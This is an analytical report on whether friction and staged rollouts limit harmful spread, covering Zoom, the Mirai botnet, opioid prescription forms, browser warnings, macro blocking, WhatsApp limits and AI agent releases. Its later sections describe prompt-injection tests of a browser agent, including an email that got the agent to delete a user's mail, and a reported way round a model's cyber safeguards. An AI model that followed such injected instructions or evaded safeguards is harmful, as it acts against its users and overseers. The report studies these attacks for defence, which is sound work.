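| 9–10 May | Required passwords on all free accounts |
| 30 May | Stopped versions older than 5.0 from joining meetings, and strengthened its encryption |

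The April change came about five weeks after American universities began moving classes online. Olivier (2020), who forwarded Zoom's email about it to a mailing list, called it a "quick fix for defaults". Zoom (2020) described both protections as existing features, so it mainly had to decide to turn them on. Zoom's *90-Day Security Plan Progress Report* (2020) announced the May deadline for updating, which gave people 33 days from the release of version 5.0. Zoom could enforce the deadline because it controlled access to the meetings. TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone* reports that a transparency report Zoom had promised wasn't ready when the 90 days ended.

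It is less clear how much the new defaults reduced intrusions. Ling and colleagues found that 70% of the calls on 4chan and 82% of those on Twitter came from insiders, often pupils who could post the password. A password appeared in 64 of the 95 tweets. Calls for disruption fell in June, but schools were closing for the summer. The study also left out intruders who guessed a meeting's number and acted alone, whom a password is most likely to stop. Ling and colleagues recommend giving each participant a unique link, which would make it easier to trace whoever shared it. Zoom already offered such links, but not by default.

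The FTC announced a settlement in November 2020 and finalised it in January 2021, on a 3–2 vote both times. Zoom had to run a full security programme, check updates for flaws before releasing them, and have an outside assessor examine its security every two years. It paid no fine (Morris, 2020, *Zoom settles FTC case accusing it of privacy missteps with no fine*), although later violations could cost up to $43,280 each. The settlement came seven months after the defaults changed, so it can't have directly caused that change. Public criticism probably mattered more, and Yuan credited journalists and security researchers with finding problems.

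### Cameras, recorders and the Mirai botnet

There is much less evidence on why people bought connected cameras. Schneier on Security's *New IoT Security Regulations* argues that buyers don't know when a product lacks proper security, so manufacturers gain nothing by paying for better security. Many of the devices that attackers took over were home routers. Internet providers often supply these, so some owners may never have chosen the product.

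Many of these devices left the factory with a password that was the same on every unit, such as "admin" or "123456". In August 2016 a program called Mirai began using these passwords to build a botnet. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed how it spread:

1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins.
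2. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, it sent the address and login to a server run by the attackers.
4. A separate program logged in and installed Mirai.
5. The newly infected device began its own search while it waited for orders to attack.

If every login on the list was equally likely, each attempt had a 16% chance of breaking into a device that used one of them, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed was 83%. Restarting the device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so another infected device could infect it again.

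Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. Mirai traffic came from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, but home connections often change address, so the researchers counted the devices searching for new targets at the start of each hour.

Most of the harm fell on people who didn't own the devices, so an owner whose camera still worked had little reason to investigate. On 21 September the botnet sent up to 623 gigabits of data a second at the website Krebs on Security, about 35 times the average attack on that site. On 21 October it overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

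In late November, attackers began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely, and the botnet briefly grew to 600,000 devices. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost their connection. But Deutsche Telekom could also update its routers automatically, so it fixed them quickly with little help from their owners.

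By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 devices were still infected. The number on Telefónica Colombia's network had fallen by 98.5% since September, and Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators had intervened. But Mirai's code had been public since 30 September 2016, and other attackers were using it to build their own versions.

### Laws against default passwords

By 2012, before Mirai appeared, a botnet called Carna had used factory passwords to hijack 420,000 devices. California's ban on default passwords took effect on 1 January 2020. According to Cluley (2018), in *California's ban on weak default passwords isn't going to fix IoT security*, it requires manufacturers either to give each device its own password or to make the owner set up a login before first use. The United Kingdom's ban followed on 29 April 2024, seven years and nine months after Mirai appeared.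 According to Carla V's *Smart devices*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, manufacturers must not supply devices with default passwords that people can easily find online. The maximum fine in the UK is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day.

The best evidence on compliance comes from just before the British law took effect. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, identified 394 manufacturers, of which 33 took part. Of these, 17 (52%) met the password rule for all their products. Some companies refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply, so the true share may have been lower. A check of public information on 70 companies found 46% fully or partly compliant. These figures could serve as a baseline for judging the law, but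 they can't show whether it worked.

Later evidence is encouraging but incomplete. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice to consumers, cites a check of 270 connected devices. Manuals were available for 170 of them, and 4.7% of those manuals, or about eight, described a default password. The other 100 devices may have been worse, and there is no comparable figure from before the laws. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed devices, describes default passwords as a persistent problem. It also reports that Mirai-type traffic was the third most common kind of network flooding attack that the security company Cloudflare recorded in early 2025. That doesn't prove the laws failed, since the traffic can come from older devices, other countries, or versions of Mirai that use other flaws.

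Schneier on Security predicted that California's law would have effects worldwide, presumably because manufacturers would rather make one version of a product than two. If the prediction is right, a researcher who compared new cameras in California with new cameras in Texas would find no difference, even if the law had improved both. It would be better to compare models designed before and after the law, and to check whether any change began when the law passed or was already under way.

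The bans also don't apply to devices already in people's homes. If owners throw away a tenth of the remaining old cameras each year, about two-thirds will still be running four years after a ban.

### Who can change a product after people have it

AI agents differ in how easily someone can fix them after release. The cases of Zoom and the cameras suggest where each kind belongs:

| Product | Who can change its defaults | What happens to copies already in use |
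|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Zoom | Most settings change centrally, and Zoom can shut out old versions |
| Hosted agent | The company running it | Much the same as Zoom |
| Deutsche Telekom's routers | The internet provider | They update automatically, though some need a restart |
| Self-installed agent, such as OpenClaw | The developer, for new versions | They stay as they are until the owner updates |
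| Fork, a separately maintained copy of an agent's code | Whoever maintains the fork | They wait for the maintainer to adopt a fix, and then for the owner to install it |
| Cameras with factory passwords | Each manufacturer, for new models | They stay vulnerable until the owner acts or throws them away |

A self-installed agent is easier to fix than a cheap camera because its owner can usually update it with one command and may see a reminder to do so. Forks are more like the cameras, since one mistake in the original code can survive in dozens of products, and some maintainers will lose interest while people are still using their versions. But a company can also manage a fork centrally. Tencent, for example, could update its one-click QClaw or close the service.

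Central control also has dangers. Zoom used an update to install the hidden program on Macs, and Mirai reached Deutsche Telekom's routers through a flaw in their remote management system. Some OpenClaw users probably lost their approval prompts by updating in April. Automatic updates protect people only if the company sending them makes good decisions and keeps attackers out of the update system.

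Self-installed agents may also have a point of control that the cameras lacked, because most of them need a language model running on a company's servers. That company could refuse requests from dangerously old versions, much as Zoom refused old versions of its app, if it could tell which version sent them. This check wouldn't cover agents that use a model on the owner's computer, and a fork could be written to misreport its version.

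### What a fair sample would include

Zoom and connected cameras are well documented because something went wrong with them, so they show how harm can follow rapid spread but not how often it does.

The figures that Ling and colleagues collected allow a slightly fairer comparison, because they searched for calls to disrupt meetings on ten services, chosen from search results and not because of their problems. Here are the five with the largest known numbers of users:

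| Service | Users, July 2020 | Calls for disruption | Calls per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 300 million | 129 | 43 |
| Google Meet | 100 million | 66 | 66 |
| Webex | 324 million | 10 | 3 |
| Skype | 100 million | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft Teams | 75 million | 1 | 1 |

By this measure Google Meet had a worse problem than Zoom, although the practice was named after Zoom. Skype's free version had neither passwords nor waiting rooms, yet there were hardly any calls to disrupt its meetings. The people using a service, especially school classes, may have mattered more than its security features. These rates are rough because companies count users differently, and Zoom's figure is for meeting participants. Five services are also far too few to separate the effects of security, audience and speed of growth.

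A fair sample would start with every product that grew past some threshold, such as 10 million users within a year, and researchers would choose it before looking up what happened next. They would record which protections each product had at launch, whether its maker could update it remotely, and how visible its use was to others, then measure harm per user the same way for all of them. They would also need products that grew slowly, to see whether speed matters, and insecure products that nobody attacked.

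Smart speakers seem to have spread quickly without Mirai's problem. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that 40% to 50% of British consumers owned one, according to DSIT. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) points out that devices such as Amazon's and Google's have no password of their own for an attacker to guess, because they connect through the owner's router or phone. Even so, testers working for the British consumer group Which? hacked a smart speaker or hub in 2022. But camera manufacturers chose to use factory passwords, and other connected products reached millions of homes without them.

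## What friction has done to harmful spread in past cases

When Zoom made passwords compulsory, it added friction to joining a meeting, but it's hard to tell how many intrusions this stopped. Other cases allow better comparisons. The table ranks six kinds of friction by the strength of the evidence, giving most weight to whether researchers measured harm, and then to how good their comparison was:

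| Rank | Kind of friction | Case | Comparison | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paperwork | Three-part prescription forms for strong painkillers | States with and without the forms | Deaths |
| 2 | Harder misuse | A painkiller redesigned to resist crushing | States with more and less misuse beforehand | Deaths |
| 3 | Warnings | Browser warnings about unsafe websites | Old and new designs | Whether people turned back |
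| 4 | Blocked defaults | Small programs inside Office files | Before and after | Attack campaigns |
| 5 | Sharing limits | Forwarding on WhatsApp | Before and after, plus a simulation | Forwarded messages |
| 6 | Waiting periods | First investments in crypto | None | Whether firms followed the rule |

The evidence on the redesigned painkiller is strong, but it mostly shows that friction can backfire. The warnings provide the best evidence of what people do at the moment of choice, because researchers tested them in a field experiment.

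### Three copies of a prescription

In the mid-1990s, five American states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines, including many opioids, on a special state form with three copies. The doctor kept one copy and the patient took the other two to the pharmacy, which sent one to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing.

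Doctors had to buy the forms and store the copies for years. They disliked the effort and the thought of officials questioning their decisions. In 2001, only 57.6% of California's doctors had requested any of the forms, so the rest couldn't prescribe these medicines.

Purdue Pharma launched its opioid painkiller OxyContin in January 1996. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) estimates the effect of the launch on overdose deaths by comparing the five states that required triplicate prescription forms with states that didn't. The five states had adopted the forms between 1939 and 1982, so they can't have been reacting to OxyContin. Before 1996, overdose deaths followed similar trends in both groups, and the rate was higher in the states with the forms.

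Purdue's research before the launch found that doctors in those states had little interest in the drug, and recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate ...". The researchers obtained these documents from lawsuits. They had no figures for early marketing in each state, but from 2013 to 2016, Purdue's payments to doctors to promote OxyContin were 44% to 71% higher per person in the states that did not have the forms in 1996.

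By 2000, those states were also receiving more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person. Use of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that did not require the form, was nearly identical in the two groups, so the gap probably came from the forms and not from a general difference in how doctors treated pain. The similar hydrocodone use also suggests that doctors who avoided OxyContin did not prescribe hydrocodone instead.

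A gap in overdose deaths then opened and kept widening:

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without the forms | Increase over the rate expected with the forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and her colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths over the whole period if they had required the forms when OxyContin arrived.

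All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, yet the gap kept growing. Lasting caution that doctors learned from the forms is unlikely to be the reason, because any such caution gave little protection in Indiana and Michigan. Those two states had also used the forms but dropped them in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the forms.

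The researchers think Purdue's marketing explains the difference better. The company aimed its sales visits at the doctors who already prescribed the most, so states where OxyContin sold slowly at first kept getting fewer visits. A modest nuisance for doctors during the launch therefore led to a large difference in promotion over two decades. Purdue evidently thought the forms were worth fighting, since its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a programme to influence the rules in the states that required them.

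Friction could affect the promoters of AI agents in the same way. Tencent's volunteers needed about 25 minutes to install OpenClaw on each laptop. If they had also had to spend half an hour securing each one, the event could have served fewer than half as many people. The company might then have promoted an agent that was easier to secure.

Only five states used the forms, so something else about those states could explain part of the gap. Four of the five are among the country's largest, so the researchers compared those four with the four largest states without them, and the estimated effect grew. It also grew when they compared the states that used the forms only with states that had other kinds of prescription monitoring. Suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths didn't follow the same pattern, which is evidence against the idea that economic despair was worse in the states without the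 forms.

Kaestner (2023), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, still calls the evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. He accepts that the drug's marketing accounts for some of the deaths, but only as part of a rise in all opioid prescriptions that began in 1991. A general rise can't easily explain the gap between the states, because hydrocodone use was similar in both groups of states. His doubts about the size of the effect are harder to answer. Powell (2025), in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, extended the data to 2020 and found effects in every demographic group. But Powell worked on the original study and used the same five states, so any flaw in the comparison would affect both studies.

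### Making a pill harder to crush

OxyContin was meant to release its dose over 12 hours, but people could get the whole dose at once by crushing the pill. Purdue added friction aimed at misuse only in 2010, 14 years after the launch, when it replaced the pill with a version that was harder to abuse.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the pill was reformulated in 2010, since the new pill should have had the largest effect where misuse was most common. Heroin deaths rose fastest in those states, starting immediately after the change. There was less evidence that total opioid deaths fell, perhaps because people had moved to other opioids. The paper attributes a substantial share of the increase in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pill.

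This is displacement, and the substitute then became more dangerous, because fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, got into the heroin supply.

The prescription forms and the new pill both made OxyContin harder to get or misuse, but they had opposite results. The most likely reason is timing. The forms were in place before most people had tried OxyContin, so few people had a reason to look for a replacement. By 2010, many people were dependent on opioids, and the new pill did nothing about that. The states with the forms also had slower growth in heroin deaths after 2010, although the difference was not statistically significant.

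Early friction can still cause displacement. After New York extended its three-part forms to benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, in 1989, doctors prescribed fewer of them and more of the alternatives, according to *Discontinuation of reimbursement of benzodiazepines in the Netherlands*. *Beyond Prescriptions Monitoring Programs* describes the same pattern in three states, where prescriptions for a less restricted class rose after the states tightened control of the strongest opioids. Hydrocodone mostly belonged to that less restricted class, so this doesn't fit well with the nearly equal hydrocodone use in the OxyContin study.

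Agents are not addictive in the way opioids are, and many people who tried OpenClaw gave it up without help. But someone who relies on an agent every day has a reason to look for a version without the new obstacle, and OpenClaw already has dozens of offshoots. Abby Alpert, who worked on both OxyContin studies, told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of one drug may not be enough, and that treating demand could be more effective. The nearest equivalent for agents is to offer regular users a safer product that does the same work, as Microsoft did for its own staff.

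### Warnings that people stop reading

A browser warning makes someone who is about to open a dangerous page choose between going back and continuing. Many experts thought nearly everyone ignored these warnings. Akhawe and Felt checked this in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), using records of more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent pages, and a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser warned that it couldn't confirm a secure connection to the real website, they continued past a third of the warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

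The difference between browsers may reflect who chooses Firefox rather than better warnings. Google later tested a new warning within Chrome that used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, it increased the share who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%.

The number of extra people who turned back overstates how many avoided harm. A connection warning often appears because the owner of a harmless site has set it up incorrectly, so some of these people lost access to a safe page. Others may have opened the same page in a different browser, which Chrome's figures would not include.

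False alarms also encourage habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequences. Someone reads the first warning carefully, continues, and comes to no harm. They read the next few less closely, and eventually click without taking in the words. Suppose a person gets 200 warnings a year and only one is about a real attack. Each time they click "continue" on one of the 199 false alarms, they become more likely to click it on the real one.

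According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, Akhawe and Felt recommended limiting the number of warnings people see. The advice is sensible, but overall rates like theirs can't show how much habituation contributed to people ignoring warnings. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same people over many warnings. The rise from 37% to 62% also doesn't show whether the new design kept its effect as people got used to it.

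A warning for an agent would also be harder to get right, because a page the browser identifies as fraudulent is dangerous to nearly everyone, whereas connecting an agent to a mailbox may be fine for one person and reckless for another.

### Blocking a feature unless someone unblocks it

A macro is a small program inside an Office document, used, for example, to fill in figures in a spreadsheet. For years, criminals infected computers by emailing documents that contained macros and persuading people to click a button that let the macros run.

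In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block macros by default in files from the internet. It replaced the simple button for enabling them with a message whose "Learn More" button led to an explanation of the danger and instructions for unblocking the file. According to NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cyber security centre, the user had to save the file and remove the mark that identified it as coming from the internet.

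Proofpoint, a security company that examines malicious email for its customers, reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using the most common type of macro fell from just under 70 to about 21, according to Computer Weekly.

There is no comparison group, so the fall could have other causes, but Microsoft's block is the most likely one. The company announced restrictions on an older type of macro in October 2021, and the changes only began reaching users in 2022. Some attackers probably switched methods as soon as they heard about the plans. Matt Wixey, a researcher at another security company, Sophos, reports a similar shift in its detections and notes that Microsoft briefly withdrew the block in July 2022.

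Attackers quickly switched to other file types, such as compressed archives, disk images and Windows shortcuts. Security Affairs' *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default* reports that their use of these rose by nearly 175% over the same period. Whether that made up for the fall in macros depends on how common the substitutes were at the start. Macro campaigns fell by about 49, so a 175% rise would have roughly offset the fall if 28 campaigns had used the other file types in October 2021.

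The attackers did lose a method that had served them for years. They then tried one substitute after another, and within a few months more than 120 campaigns had used files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint's researchers, as quoted by CISO2CISO, thought it unlikely that any single method would last as macros had. Constantly finding new methods takes up criminals' time, but it also takes up defenders' time. None of these figures shows whether fewer people became victims.

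The block's advantage was that it protected people who did nothing and required effort only from those who wanted to remove it. An agent's developer could block add-ons from unknown authors in the same way. Attackers would probably respond by changing how they deliver harmful programs, as the yahoofinance add-on's author did.

### Limits on passing a message on

WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. The original limit was 256. By the second half of 2018 it was 20, or five in India, where rumours about child abductions had led to lynchings. Fortune (2019) reported that WhatsApp was extending the limit of five to the rest of the world. In April 2020, the company limited messages that had already been through a long chain of forwards to one chat at a time.

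People can still send such a message to 50 chats, but only one at a time. In Bass's terms, the limit reduces imitation, because each person who forwards the message reaches fewer others for the same effort.

WhatsApp (2020) reported that its earlier limits had reduced all forwarding by 25%. In April 2020, two weeks after the one-chat limit, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures come from the company and compare one period with an earlier one. For the 70% figure, the earlier period was the start of the pandemic, when WhatsApp said forwarding had increased significantly, so some of that fall might have happened anyway.

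The fall also concerns only messages that WhatsApp recognised as highly forwarded, and WhatsApp often fails to recognise them. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political discussion groups in Brazil. It found that users could easily get round the limits, and that 59% of the duplicated content that should have carried the "forwarded many times" label didn't have it. If some people responded to the limit by saving a picture and sending it as new, the official count would fall while the picture kept spreading.

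An earlier simulation suggests what the limits can achieve when people obey them. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, recorded who belonged to which public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Indian network was the largest, with 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. They then simulated a message spreading through these groups:

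1. One user, chosen at random, sends a message to some of their groups, up to the limit.
2. Everyone in those groups sees it.
3. Each person who has seen it may, with a fixed probability, send it on under the same limit.
4. This continues until the message dies out or has reached everyone.

In a simulation, limits on forwarding slowed the spread by about a factor of ten, but a highly shareable message still reached the whole network. It did so partly because people in the basic version of the simulation never lose interest in a message, so a lower limit can delay its spread but is unlikely to stop it.

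The researchers therefore also simulated messages that expired, with a limit of five chats. A message that stayed interesting for 100 rounds reached more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually reached almost all. In the real groups, 80% of images lasted no more than two days. A delay can stop a message that people tire of quickly, but it has much less effect on one that stays interesting. The simulation covers only public groups and predates the one-chat limit, which may have a larger effect.

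Interest in OpenClaw lasted for months, so a delay alone would probably not have prevented most installations. It could still have reduced the number of unprotected users by giving the developers time to build safeguards. In the Bass example, halving the strength of imitation more than halved the unprotected share of the market at week 6.

### A day to think again

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced a waiting period for people buying cryptoassets, such as Bitcoin, from a firm for the first time. A new customer who asks for a direct offer to invest must confirm the request at least 24 hours later before the firm may send the offer, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*. The FCA wanted to give people time to make an informed choice.

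The rule took effect on 8 October 2023, along with requirements for risk warnings and checks that customers understood what they were buying. The FCA also banned "refer a friend" bonuses, according to Professional Adviser. That ban acts directly on social contagion because it stops firms from paying customers to recruit people they know.

The evaluation so far covers only whether firms followed the rules. The FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) lists good and poor practice. The law firm Ashurst notes in *FCA Publishes Review of Cryptoasset Financial Promotions* that some firms hadn't clearly explained why customers had to wait or for how long. Customers who don't know the reason for a delay may mistake it for a slow website and not use it to reconsider.

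Nobody has shown that the waiting period led people to invest less or lose less. Comparing crypto purchases before and after October 2023 wouldn't show whether it did, since several rules began on the same day and crypto prices keep changing. A firm could get better evidence by making a randomly chosen half of its new customers wait three days instead of one, then recording how many confirmed and how much they later lost. It would also need to ask those who dropped out whether they had bought elsewhere, perhaps from a foreign seller that ignored the rule.

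A waiting period could slow the spread of an agent even if it changed nobody's mind. In the Bass example, suppose everyone who decides to install the agent has to wait a day and then installs it. Each new user starts influencing others a day later, and these delays add up as one user prompts the next. Adoption peaks about five days later than it would without the wait, and the unprotected share at week 6 falls from 28.5% to about 23%. If the wait also changed some people's minds, any benefit from that would be additional.

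### Whether friction mainly burdens careful people

An objection to all these measures is that careful people read the warnings and fill in the forms, while reckless people click through and criminals find another way. Friction would then deter the users least likely to cause harm.

Suppose 1,000 people want to install an agent, half of them careful and half careless, and that each careless user causes four times as much harm. If an obstacle deters 40% of the careful people but only 10% of the careless, the number of installations falls by 25% but harm falls by only 16%. (These numbers are invented.)

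Chrome's redesigned warning is the clearest evidence against a strong form of the objection, that friction affects only people who are already careful. Out of every 100 people warned, about 25 more turned back than with the old warning, which they would have ignored. The prescription forms also seem to have reduced deaths, which they could hardly have done if they had only inconvenienced doctors and patients who were already careful.

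The forms also burdened careful people. A Californian in severe pain whose doctor had no forms had to find another doctor or accept a weaker medicine. Prescription monitoring can lead to undertreated pain as well as fewer harmful events, according to *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of policies for reducing opioid use. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* measures deaths but not untreated pain, so it can't show whether the forms did more good than harm.

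The best support for the objection comes from Australia, where doctors had to get approval before prescribing alprazolam, a sedative, through the national subsidy scheme. *Comparison of Prescribing Patterns Before and After Implementation of a National Policy* reports that subsidised dispensing fell by 51.2%. But doctors also wrote about 2,000 more prescriptions a month, each requiring a visit and an approval. The scheme had stopped covering refills and the strongest tablets, and many doctors responded by requesting larger quantities. A substantial share of patients still received far more than the recommended dose.

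The approval did little to discourage high doses because asking for a large amount took hardly more effort than asking for a small one. Britain's crypto rule has a similar weakness, since the wait is the same whether someone plans to invest £20 or their savings. The wait also applies separately at each firm, so a careful person who switches to a better one has to wait again.

Friction burdens careful people less when it applies only to the riskiest actions. WhatsApp lets people forward a message that has already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. This limit affects few ordinary conversations, because such messages made up only about 1% of the content that users in India and Brazil donated to the research project *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024). WhatsApp acknowledges that some of them are useful or enjoyable, such as jokes and prayers, but people can still pass them on.

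For an agent, the equivalent would be an obstacle that appears when someone gives it access to a mailbox while strangers can send it commands, rather than during every installation. If careful people in the example never combine those two settings, and the obstacle again deters 10% of careless people, harm falls by 8%, half as much as before. But only 50 people give up on the agent, instead of 250.

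## Staged release and permission prompts for AI agents

A developer can also control how fast a product spreads by choosing who gets it first. OpenAI tried this with a language model in 2019, and companies that run agents on their own servers have since used small pilots and restricted access. Many agents also ask users to approve each risky action, but users approve nearly everything.

### What nine months bought for GPT-2

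In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a person typed in, sometimes convincingly. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model. It hoped that few would, and that everyone else would gain time to discuss the consequences. Larger versions followed in stages. (A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and a rough measure of its size.)

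| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | GPT-2 could write convincing text, often after a few tries |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse |

Four research partners studied the full GPT-2 model before OpenAI released it to the public. Cornell University researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. A later Cornell survey scored the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and that of the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model, so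 the earlier stage helped it decide on the next one.

The lack of evidence of misuse is less informative, because people who write spam with a model have no reason to report it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the release, linked talk of misuse in online forums to press coverage of the first announcement. OpenAI's warning may therefore have attracted some of the interest in misuse that the company was worried about.

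Other people's copies of GPT-2 limited how long OpenAI could withhold the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, said he would publish his own version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to OpenAI, nobody had published a model of that size by August, so persuasion and shared norms seem to have worked for a while. Then Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released one before OpenAI did, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had trained it using about $50,000 of cloud computing provided by Google. They argued that since so many people could do the same, releasing the model would help others learn to detect its output.

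A developer can also lose control of a staged release through a leak. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model itself leaked 12 days later.

### A browser agent for 1,000 people

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. The extension lets Anthropic's model click, type and fill in forms in a person's browser. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with an agent acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive.

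Anthropic had tested the agent on 123 cases of prompt injection. With no added defences, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted them. New defences cut the rate to 11.2%, which Willison still called "a catastrophic failure rate". The defences included better instructions to the model, a block on risky kinds of website such as financial services, and early versions of classifiers, smaller models that look for signs of an attack. All of these tests ran in a mode where the agent acted without asking. By default, it asked before actions such as purchases.

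Anthropic named no attack rate that would trigger wider access, saying only that it wanted to get "much closer to zero". It widened access twice, using a harder test each time:

| Stage | Who could use it | Test | Attacks that succeeded with the latest defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 prepared cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 tries at each setting | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
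| 2026 | Everyone on a paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% to 0.3% (newest models) |

The pilot's own defences also did little against a persistent attacker in the November test. According to Anthropic, they reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved defences reduced it to 1.4%. The company said that even 1% "represents meaningful risk".

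Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that in an even harsher third test, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the strongest defences of November 2025. Anthropic had earlier cited a rate of 1.4% for nearly the same combination to justify opening the agent to all Max subscribers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed how it judged success. But an attack rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent, so it goes out of date as attackers improve.

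None of these figures comes from the pilot's users. Anthropic said the pilot would reveal real attacks that internal tests could not, and it now uses real-world monitoring to train its models. But neither announcement of wider access includes the number of incidents among users. The general release also let many more people use the agent and, at the same time, stopped requiring their approval for every action.

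OpenAI had also started with a limited release. In January 2025 it offered Operator, an agent with its own web browser, only to US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Six months later it folded Operator into ChatGPT Agent, which people on cheaper plans could use. A high price keeps the first group small, but the people who can pay it aren't necessarily careful and may have more to steal.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

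Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, for a different reason. It feared what users would do with a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in credits, so they could find flaws in their own systems first. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that about 150 more organisations joined later.

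Despite the restriction, a few unauthorised people were using the model on the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported. Defenders were also slow to use their head start. By September they had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 was the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, but with classifiers that sent risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity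 tests because Opus 4.8 was answering the requests.

The launch soon ran into trouble. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this account:

1. Researchers at Amazon found a way of asking that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.
2. On 12 June the US government learned of this and barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.
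3. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws.
4. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
5. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic could withdraw the model from every user at once, which OpenClaw's developers could not have done. Within three days, outsiders found a problem that testing before the launch had not prevented, although Anthropic considers it minor.

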